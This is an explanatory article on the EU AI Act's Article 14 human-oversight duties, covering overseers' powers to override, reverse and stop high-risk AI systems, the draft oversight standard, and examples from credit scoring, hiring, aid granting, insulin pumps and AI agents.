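# Override and stop powers for human overseers under the EU AI Act

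## What does the AI Act require, and when does it apply?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It governs how companies and public bodies may develop, sell and use AI systems in the Union, with stricter rules for systems that pose more danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the makers of the riskier systems to design them so that a person can monitor them in use, reject or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 14 does not apply until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

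### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It permits high-risk systems, the next level down, on conditions that include human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems pose little or no risk.

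Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The second applies if the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs for an employer, scoring exams, or rating the credit of people who ask for a loan.

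Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends almost entirely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its maker describes in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is still high-risk if a company rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or marketing.

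Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) uses the draft's hiring examples to show how fine the distinction can be. A tool that extracts data from CVs can be exempt, while one that ranks the candidates is high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from the recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can also be exempt, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself.

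Under the draft, human involvement, such as having a person check the output, "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider may cite the kind of human involvement as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, but cannot lower the classification just by adding a reviewer. If it could, a company that already had an overseer could avoid the duty to equip one, which would defeat Article 14.

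The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. It seems not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also covers only classification. The Commission promised in the draft to issue further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, and those would have to cover Article 14.

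### Providers, deployers and overseers

The Act divides responsibility between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses the system professionally under its own authority. Both definitions come from Article 3, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* prints them alongside the oversight rules. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

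The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system, such as a recruiter in the chain's personnel office. The Act has no single word for this person and uses the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". An overseer is always an individual, while providers and deployers are usually organisations.

A deployer can become a provider without writing any software if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. Such an organisation takes on the provider's duties, including making sure that an overseer can override and stop the agent.

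### The oversight requirement

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer's role is therefore demanding, since it consists in part of handling risks that the engineering has not removed.

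Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or over-rely, automatically on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
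- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

Point (d) contains the override powers and point (e) the stop power. The other three points cover what an overseer needs to know to use these powers well. For example, a recruiter who cannot tell what a candidate's score means has little basis for rejecting the score.

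The overseer must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and under Article 14(3) the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A credit-scoring program and a surgical robot therefore need not have the same controls. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift that rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

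The idea of giving human overseers override and stop powers predates the Act. In 2019 an expert group convened by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary document with seven requirements, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". The guidelines list several forms that oversight could take, including the choice not to use a system in a given situation and the ability to override its decision. Their checklist for developers includes a question about a stop button.

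In 2021 the Commission proposed making human oversight, previously only advised, a legal duty for high-risk systems. The proposal already included the override powers and the "stop" button. During their negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the wording about halting in a safe state. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they also added a chapter on general-purpose models before the final version appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024.

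### The postponement

Article 14 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay this. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval on 29 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates publication to 24 July and entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards providers were supposed to rely on did not exist yet.

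| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses (hiring, exams, credit and so on) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, but nothing in the article is labelled. Other parts of the Act kept their earlier dates. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the transparency duties since August 2026.

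According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that is on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027, and that nobody substantially modifies, may therefore never need an override function under the Act. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

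The Omnibus also somewhat narrowed the range of systems to which Article 14 will apply, though the wording of the oversight duty is the same as in 2024. An AI system now counts as having a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. One that merely assists the user or optimises performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of Annex I, where fewer of the Act's obligations apply. The Commission may now also limit how far the Act applies to a particular kind of product if the safety law for that product already contains equivalent requirements.

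### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 gives little engineering detail. It does not specify how fast a system must stop or how to test whether an overseer can really reverse an output. Such details belong in a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that translates legal requirements into specifications. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Providers can choose whether to follow the standard, but once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, systems that follow it have a presumption of conformity. Public authorities then have the burden of disproving compliance, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards. Before citing a standard, the Commission must check that it adequately reflects the law.

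In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Official sources give different dates for the new deadline. The Parliament's timeline has August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the EU has August 2026. The oversight standard was unfinished on both dates. The first of the set to be cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on providers' quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still in development that month.

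The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, the third part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" whose other parts cover logging and transparency. BSI, the British standards body, describes it on its consultation page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, as mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service (in other words, providers). DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced a result.

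DIN sells the draft for €105.20 or more, but the free table of contents shows how closely it follows Article 14(4). The draft has separate clauses titled "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". Other clauses cover testing for automation bias, reaction time, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, a possibility that Article 14 does not mention. An annex matches the clauses to the Act's requirements.

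Several steps remain before the draft has any legal effect. A European standard normally goes from public enquiry to a formal vote. In October 2025, however, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for a group of delayed AI standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on one of these standards goes well, they skip the vote, publish the text and keep the comments for the next version. The announcement does not name prEN 18229-3. If the measures do cover it, the first edition, which providers would be using when the duty begins, could leave objections to its handling of overrides or safe states unanswered.

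Who writes these texts is in dispute. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (European Ombudsman, 2025) describes a civil society organisation's complaint about how little the standards bodies have to disclose. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

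The published standard will create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Until then, a provider designing a system for December 2027 has to work from the wording of Article 14 and justify its own reading of it.

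## What can an overseer do with an output?

Under Article 14(4)(d), an overseer must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" a high-risk system "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act defines none of these verbs, so a provider has to work out what the software must do to support each one.

### The four powers

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer who oversees the tool could respond in four ways.

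| Power | What the loan officer does | What the software has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Not use | Decides the application without the tool | A path from application to decision that bypasses the tool |
| Disregard | Gives the score no weight | A pause between the output and any effect |
| Override | Replaces "refuse" with another outcome | A free choice of outcome, which all later steps follow |
| Reverse | Cancels a refusal that has already taken effect | A record of what the output set off, and a way to undo each part |

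An officer who disregards the score judges the application afresh and may still refuse it. Overriding the score means replacing it with a different answer, which the contract, the letter to the applicant and every other later step must then follow. If the tool only gives advice, the software has to do almost nothing to let the officer disregard it, because nothing happens until the officer decides. If the tool refuses applications by itself, the officer can disregard a refusal only if the software delays it long enough for the officer to step in.

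To override an output, a loan officer must be free to choose what replaces it. A screen that offers only "accept" and "send back for rescoring" does not give the officer that choice, and neither does one that lets the officer lower the loan amount but not raise it.

The option not to use the tool can be the hardest to provide, because it depends on things outside the tool. The bank needs the applicant's data in a form that a person can read, and staff who can still assess a loan by hand. The bank loses this option if its software won't open a file until it has calculated a score. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that such options exist. According to its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), many systems favour automation over manual input, and their controls can be too slow or unclear for an operator who has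 spotted an error.

### One requirement or several?

Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, asks in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) whether point (d) contains one requirement or two. Wojdyło argues that if the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output is a separate requirement, the Act in effect bans high-risk systems whose outputs are irreversible. Many such systems exist, including some that run critical infrastructure, classify alarm calls or serve as medical devices.

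Wojdyło therefore interprets the point according to its purpose, which is to avoid harmful effects. A provider can achieve this by letting the overseer keep the system out of a particular case or by making its outputs reversible. If the outputs are irreversible, only the first option is left, and the overseer needs it before each output takes effect.

Wojdyło gives the example of a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. Once removed, a student has lost the chance to complete the exam, so the overseer must see each proposed removal in advance, with enough time to decide whether to allow it after reviewing the evidence.

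The word "or" can also be read as giving the overseer the choice between the four powers, which means the provider has to support all of them by default. Similarly, if a rule says that customers must be able to pay by card or in cash, a shop that takes only cards breaks it. This reading would not ban irreversible systems, because the opening words of Article 14(4), "as appropriate and proportionate", already excuse providers from supporting a power when that is impossible.

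Both readings lead to the same design for the exam system but differ on systems with reversible outputs, such as the credit-scoring tool. Wojdyło's reading would allow a tool that the bank cannot bypass for a single applicant, as long as an officer can undo the refusal. On the other reading, the provider would also have to build the bypass or explain why it would be inappropriate. This broader reading seems closer to the text, which describes what overseers must be able to do and doesn't let providers choose among those abilities. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question, and Wojdyło presents the narrower reading as only one possible interpretation.

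The phrase "in any particular situation" means that the power applies to individual cases. The officer must be able to set aside one applicant's score while colleagues go on using the tool for everyone else, so a switch that only turns the tool off for the whole bank is not enough.

The word "any" also counts against a closed list of permitted reasons for an override. A provider can reasonably ask the officer to record why they departed from the score. But if the software blocks an override unless one of five reasons applies, the officer cannot override the score in situations that the provider did not foresee. The provider can still offer guidance, and *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide if, when and how to intervene.

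### Can a provider leave a power out?

The wording of point (d) has hardly changed since the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the qualifier before it has. Under the proposal, overseers were to have these abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances". A later draft changed this to "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", and the final text keeps only "as appropriate and proportionate".

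Dropping "to the circumstances" probably has little effect, since Article 14(3) already covers the context of use. Adding "proportionate" matters more because it gives a provider grounds to argue that a control would cost too much for the risk it addresses.

Wojdyło distinguishes proportionality from appropriateness. Proportionality governs how intensive oversight should be, so an overseer might check a low-risk system at intervals and watch a highly autonomous one constantly. Appropriateness governs how well a measure fits the kind of system, so a provider might not have to offer the choice not to use a system whose effects are easy to undo. But Wojdyło warns against using appropriateness as a general excuse. If a system is so fast that nobody can intervene, the provider should normally change the system, even if that makes it less efficient.

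On this view, a provider can leave out a power if it would be meaningless for the system or if another power does the same job equally well, but not just because it is expensive or slows the system down. A credit-scoring tool with no override would fail that test, since a bank can easily let an officer enter a different decision. An insulin pump that cannot reverse an injected dose could pass if a doctor approves each dose beforehand.

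The draft standard on human oversight could settle some of this in its clauses on disregarding (5.7.2), overriding (5.7.3) and reversing (5.7.4). But the clause titles DIN has published do not show whether every system needs all three functions, or what counts as a reversal. None of the drafters seems to have published an account of the clauses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses drafts of the AI standards from January 2026, when human oversight still belonged to the first part of the framework. It describes only the publicly known scope of the oversight draft because the content was confidential.

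The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the specifications on human oversight to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. Where applicable, standards must also include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. A standard that only partly covers a requirement must state in an annex what it leaves out. If the final standard did not cover reversing an output, a provider could not rely on it for a presumption of conformity on that point.

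### Each decision, or totals and samples?

Article 14 explicitly requires a check on every output only for remote biometric identification, so lawmakers probably did not mean to require one for every other system.

Approving every output does not guarantee oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies how people take part in automated processes, argues that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is not an overseer. On its reading, Article 14 requires the person to be prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene.

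An overseer who sees only totals cannot override individual decisions. Wojdyło describes a system that decides on pay rises, whose overseer checks only whether overall results keep to a set level of parity. This overseer could notice a skewed pattern and have it corrected for the future, but could not override the decision on one employee's rise without having seen it.

Where outputs can be reversed, Wojdyło accepts reviewing only a sample. An overseer could review the decisions that people challenge and regularly test some of the others. The EDPS is more sceptical because reviewers see the sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, particularly if the system works badly for a small group. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

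Spain's AI supervisory agency is stricter still. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends that in high-risk uses a person usually validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It advises against relying on later review, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. The guide is not binding, and it goes further than Article 14.

These positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish having a power from using it. Because point (d) covers "any particular situation", the overseer must be able to reach every output, but the number they examine can vary with the risk. The overseer can use a sample to find cases that need attention, but the software must still let them open and change cases outside the sample.

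### A hiring tool that shows 20 of 500 applicants

The difference matters most when a system decides what the overseer gets to see. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening process. Software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then reviews the shortlist and makes the final decision.

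Suppose that 500 people apply and the software shows the recruiter only 20. The recruiter can reject any of the 20, or prefer the candidate in 20th place to the one in first. But the software has also excluded the other 480, 96% of the applicants, and the recruiter cannot override any of those decisions. Some may be simple mistakes. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting information from CVs is still difficult because their layout and phrasing vary so much. An excellent applicant with a two-column CV could score badly because the software misread it, without the recruiter ever finding out.

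A recruiter can reject the shortlist, which the provider might argue is the system's output, but would then have nothing to put in its place. Annex III lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use separately from evaluating candidates, so excluding applicants is hard to treat as a side effect of producing the shortlist. According to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, oversight has to be built into the workflow itself, so a manager's signature on the final hire does not solve the problem either.

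To give the recruiter a real override, the tool would need to keep all 500 applications searchable, show why each excluded applicant scored as they did, and let the recruiter add anyone to the shortlist. It would also need to hold back rejections until the recruiter has had a chance to review the applications and change the shortlist.

The recruiter would not have to read all 500 applications, but reading a few of the excluded ones is a weak substitute for having access to them all. If the tool has wrongly excluded 10 good applicants, a recruiter who reads 24 of the 480 excluded applications at random has about a 40% chance of finding any of them. Such a sample might reveal that the tool misreads a certain kind of CV, but it will rarely help a particular applicant. For that, the recruiter needs to be able to find the person's application and change the result.

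### When nobody can undo the effects

An overseer can reverse an output only while its effects can still be undone. Once the hiring tool has sent 480 rejection emails, the recruiter can correct a score in the database but cannot unsend the emails or bring back an applicant who has since taken another job. The EDPS gives a more serious example, in which police arrest someone a system has identified and release them after a person checks the case. The check corrects the result but cannot undo the arrest.

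The problem grows with AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in several steps using other software. An agent may send messages, make payments or change databases without asking for approval each time. Nannini and colleagues describe a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks the candidates, holds first interviews by chat, books further interviews and drafts the rejections. Each step builds on the one before, so if the agent misreads a CV at the start, the recruiter may later have to correct the ranking, free an interview slot that has gone to someone else and write to an applicant who has already received a rejection. Halting the agent would prevent further steps but would not undo those already taken.

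*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the requirements of Article 14(4) naively assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. This criticism is strong where an agent acts within seconds on other companies' systems, since neither the provider nor the deployer controls what happens there. It is weaker where the provider knows in advance which steps are irreversible.

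In that case the provider can require a human decision before the agent acts. The recruitment agent could rank applicants and draft emails without approval, since a recruiter can still change a ranking or delete a draft. It would then wait for approval before sending anything. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this kind of anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, but finds it unclear who would be responsible for carrying it out.

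To know where an agent should wait, a provider needs a complete list of what the agent can do to the outside world. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic compliance task is to inventory the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents.

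### The aid-granting system in the Spanish guide

AESIA covers point (d) briefly in section 4.1.4.4 of its guide and later illustrates it with an invented system that helps a public authority grant aid to families. The system analyses each application and proposes an amount. An official then examines each application, checks the proposal against the family's economic and social information, and sets the final amount.

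This design supports two of the powers well. The official can disregard a proposal, because the system pays nothing by itself, and can override it by setting a different amount. The software records both the proposal and the official's decision, so the authority can later see where they differed. The official also examines every application, so no family is screened out before a person sees its application, which is what happens to the 480 job applicants. It would happen to families too if the authority let the system first filter out those that appeared ineligible.

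The example is less clear about whether the official can choose not to use the system. AESIA lists this among an overseer's general options, but the official in the example starts from a proposal the system has already made. For the official to have a real choice, the software would have to let them open a family's file and decide the amount without seeing the proposal. This could matter for a family whose situation does not fit the system's categories, such as one that lost its income last week.

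An output is easy to reverse until the authority pays. Afterwards, the authority can top up a payment that was too low, but recovering an overpayment means asking a poor family for money it may have spent. A family that wrongly received nothing may have missed its rent before anyone corrects the mistake. AESIA therefore wants the official to decide before the system's proposal takes effect. It chooses the same design for its other example, an insulin pump, where a doctor must confirm or adjust each dose before the patient receives it.

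An override function can have little effect if the organisation does not support its use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

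## What must a stop function do?

Under Article 14(4)(e), in the text that the European Commission reproduces, an overseer must be able to "intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or interrupt it with a "stop" button or "a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. A loan officer would need this power if a credit-scoring tool started refusing everyone from one town, because rejecting one score leaves the tool running for every other applicant.

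### Intervening and interrupting

The Act does not define "intervene" or "interrupt". In ordinary usage, an overseer who intervenes changes how the system works while it keeps running, and one who interrupts it stops it. The loan officer could intervene by having the tool send every application from that town to a person, or interrupt the tool so that it stops scoring anyone.

As in point (d), the word "or" leaves unclear whether the provider may choose which ability to supply. Since point (e) also describes what overseers must be able to do, the better reading is again that they need both, unless one would be inappropriate or disproportionate. This reading also makes practical sense, because an overseer with only an off switch must choose between a faulty service and none, and one with only adjustable settings can't do anything about a fault that the settings don't reach. AESIA's oversight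 guide recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation whatever the system's level of autonomy, along with a business continuity plan for restoring the process it supported.

Because the Act allows "a similar procedure", the provider does not have to fit a physical button. An on-screen command, a key switch or a short written routine could qualify if, as with a button, one person can trigger it and the system promptly halts. A support ticket that the provider answers the next morning would be too slow to qualify.

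The procedure can also depend on the deployer. Article 14(3) lets a provider build an oversight measure into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify one for the deployer to carry out. If a scoring model runs on the provider's servers for 50 banks, one bank cannot reasonably switch it off for the other 49. It can instead disconnect the model from its own loan software, which has the same effect for that bank.

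Recital 73 calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. For a stop function, this suggests that the control should not depend on the software it has to stop, because a frozen program cannot process a click on its own stop button.

Backup systems can also defeat a stop. In its robustness guide, AESIA (2025) describes a system that estimates whether a report to the police is false. Because citizens can file reports at any station at any time, the provider runs the system in several data centres so that a failure in one does not suspend the service. But if the infrastructure treats a deliberate halt as a failure, another copy will take over. The stop signal therefore has to reach every copy and switch off the automatic takeover.

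### How "a safe state" entered the text

The safe-state wording seems to come from the amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, published in the Official Journal as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain it. Parliament also appears to have wanted an exception where human interference would increase the risk, but the final text has none.

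Leaving out the exception matters for any system that is dangerous to switch off. With the exception, a provider could have argued that such a system needs no stop function because stopping it is risky. Under the final text, the provider must first try to find a safe way to stop the system. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" could still excuse the provider if there is no safe way, but the provider would have to show that.

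The Act does not define a safe state either. A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system does not itself create an unacceptable danger. Article 14(2) requires oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which suggests that dangers to any of the three count. A benefits system that physically harms nobody when it halts could still be in an unsafe state if its last instruction, to suspend a thousand families' payments, stays in force.

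### Emergency stops on machines

Machinery law has regulated stopping for much longer. Under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, most machines need an emergency stop that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. It must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening a press to free a trapped hand. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The Regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. This exemption is narrower than the one Parliament seems to have wanted for AI, because it covers only stops that would not help, rather than every stop that could do harm.

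ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, allows two kinds. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the machine's moving parts. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring the parts to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A robot arm that would drop its load without power may need a category 1 stop. Under the standard, the emergency stop takes priority over all other functions, but manufacturers cannot use it as a substitute for guards and other protection.

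A machine's emergency stop is only a partial model for stopping an AI system. A machine is dangerous mostly because it moves, so bringing it to rest usually makes it safe. Many AI systems produce decisions that people may depend on, so stopping one can itself cause harm. Anyone nearby can also use a machine's emergency stop, while Article 14 gives the stop power to the assigned overseer.

The two laws are now less directly connected. The AI Act used to list machinery in Section A of Annex I, which covers products subject to both the Act's high-risk requirements and their own safety law. Amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to an AI system that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one.

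Instead, the Commission must add requirements for such systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but need not copy them. The Commission could therefore combine the stop power with the existing emergency-stop rules.

Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, systems that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform to the new machinery requirements. The standard on human oversight could therefore affect how an AI-controlled robot arm stops, even though Article 14 doesn't cover the arm. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Article 14 will apply to them directly from August 2028, except where the Commission limits requirements that duplicate medical device law.

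### Stopping an insulin pump

Switching a system off can be dangerous, as with an insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and a pump usually gives them only the fast-acting kind, which wears off within hours. If the pump stops delivering insulin, the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within a day. Delivering too much can lower the patient's blood sugar until they lose consciousness.

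AESIA's introductory guide to the Act (2025) uses the fictional example of a smart insulin pump, with a hospital as the deployer. The pump records the patient's blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, predicts a trend from them and delivers insulin automatically. It also sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. Real systems of this type combine a pump, a continuous glucose monitor and a control algorithm (Beato Víbora and Quirós López, 2026, *Guía de Uso de Sistemas de Asa Cerrada*), and a safe stop has to treat these parts differently.

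Imagine that the algorithm begins to order doses that are too high. A safe stop could work like this:

| Function | What happens after the stop |
|---|---|
| Calculating doses | Halts at once, and the pump cancels any calculated dose it has not finished delivering |
| Delivering insulin | Continues at a fixed background rate that the doctor set earlier for this patient |
| Measuring blood sugar | Continues, unless the sensor caused the problem |
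| Alarms | Continue, and inform both patient and doctor that automatic dosing is off |
| Monthly reports | Can halt |

The background rate is the fallback dose. AESIA's oversight guide does not specify a background rate, although a pump without one would leave the patient with no insulin. A comparison of real pumps by the Sociedad Española de Diabetes shows how a manufacturer can provide one. In manual mode, one pump delivers background insulin in a programmed pattern and, if it has glucose monitor data, suspends delivery when blood sugar is low or before it becomes low.

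That suspension relies on the sensor, so a faulty sensor that caused the wrong doses could also make the pump withhold insulin for no reason. The fallback would then have to ignore the sensor, and the patient would need to check their blood sugar with a finger-prick test. The safe state for the pump may therefore depend on which part has failed.

The last row of the table uses a distinction from AESIA's guide to risk management. If the system fails to read the values that determine how much insulin a patient needs, the patient's life is at risk. If it fails to send the monthly summary to the patient's phone, the effect on their health is much smaller. A provider can sort every function this way before deciding what a stop should leave running.

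Someone also has to trigger the stop. AESIA's guide to serious incidents gives an example in which an alarm alerts a hospital's medical manager that a patient's next dose is unusual, although the blood values are similar to earlier ones. The manager then opens a request in the system for queries to the provider. This may be a good way to have the fault investigated, but it is too slow to protect the patient from the next dose. The manager, the doctor or the patient must be able to stop automatic dosing first.

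After the stop, the patient has to take over part of the algorithm's work, especially giving the extra insulin for meals. Besides reporting an error, the alarm should therefore indicate that automatic dosing has ended, what the pump is now delivering and what the patient has to do.

AESIA's oversight guide describes a version of the pump in which a doctor approves each dose. Stopping this version is simpler because the doctor can work out the dose without the system's proposal. But even if nobody presses stop, the patient gets no dose when the doctor doesn't respond, so the system also needs a fallback for unanswered proposals.

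### Stopping a credit-scoring service

Halting a credit-scoring tool leaves a queue of undecided applications, which is usually less urgent than a missed insulin dose. AESIA makes a similar point about its aid-granting system, which only makes proposals and does not have to work immediately.

The queue can still grow quickly. If a bank receives 400 applications a day and its staff can decide 40 by hand, 1,800 applicants will be waiting after five working days without the tool. Some may lose a house because the seller will not wait, and others may turn to a more expensive lender. The bank can reduce the harm by deciding the applications with the nearest deadlines first, if its software still lets staff open and sort the files.

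What the software does with an undecided case matters more than the delay. If it refuses any application without a score after 48 hours, stopping the tool will cause 360 refusals a day that nobody has decided on. If it approves them, the bank will lend to people who cannot repay. In a safe state, the applications stay open, applicants are told there is a delay, and no later program treats a missing score as a bad one.

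The officer also needs to know where the tool stopped. It may have scored an application but not yet sent the result, or sent a refusal that the bank's records do not show. Without a list of such cases, staff might decide some applications twice and miss others.

### When the system is faster than the overseer

A stop function prevents harm only if the overseer can use it in time. The overseer has to notice the problem, decide what to do and trigger the stop, and the system has to halt, all before the fault causes serious harm.

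A provider can make a stop effective by delaying the consequences of an output, even if the overseer reacts no faster. Suppose a credit-scoring tool decides ten applications a second and the bank officer overseeing it needs two minutes to react. The tool will decide 1,200 more applications in that time. This is too many if the bank sends its decision letters at once, but it may be tolerable if the bank holds them for a day, since the officer can stop the tool and correct the decisions before anyone receives them.

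If a system cannot wait for a human to respond, its provider can limit how much it does in the meantime. Suppose an insulin pump calculates a dose every five minutes and the doctor takes 30 minutes to answer an alarm. The pump can deliver six more doses before the doctor stops it. If the patient can safely tolerate three excess units of insulin, limiting each dose to half a unit would keep the total within that margin. (The figures are invented, and a real limit would depend on the patient.) Such a limit is a built-in constraint of the kind recital 73 describes, as long as the algorithm cannot raise it.

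The system can also stop itself. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions fail-safe plans by which a system safely interrupts its own operation when it detects certain anomalies. AESIA's robustness guide combines this with human oversight by having the system first alert the people responsible, then shut down automatically if nobody responds within a period the provider has established as safe. For the insulin pump, "shutting down" would have to mean switching to the background rate.

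An automatic shutdown does not replace the stop power, because it responds only to problems that the provider foresaw. An overseer may notice other problems, such as a credit-scoring tool that runs without errors but treats one town unfairly. Point (e) also gives the stop power to a person, so a provider who relied only on automatic shutdown would need to explain why a human stop was inappropriate or disproportionate.

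Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) do not make oversight of such a system optional as a whole. They qualify the duty to build measures into the system, and the article also mentions measures that the deployer can take. Wojdyło's view that the provider should normally change such a system fits this wording.

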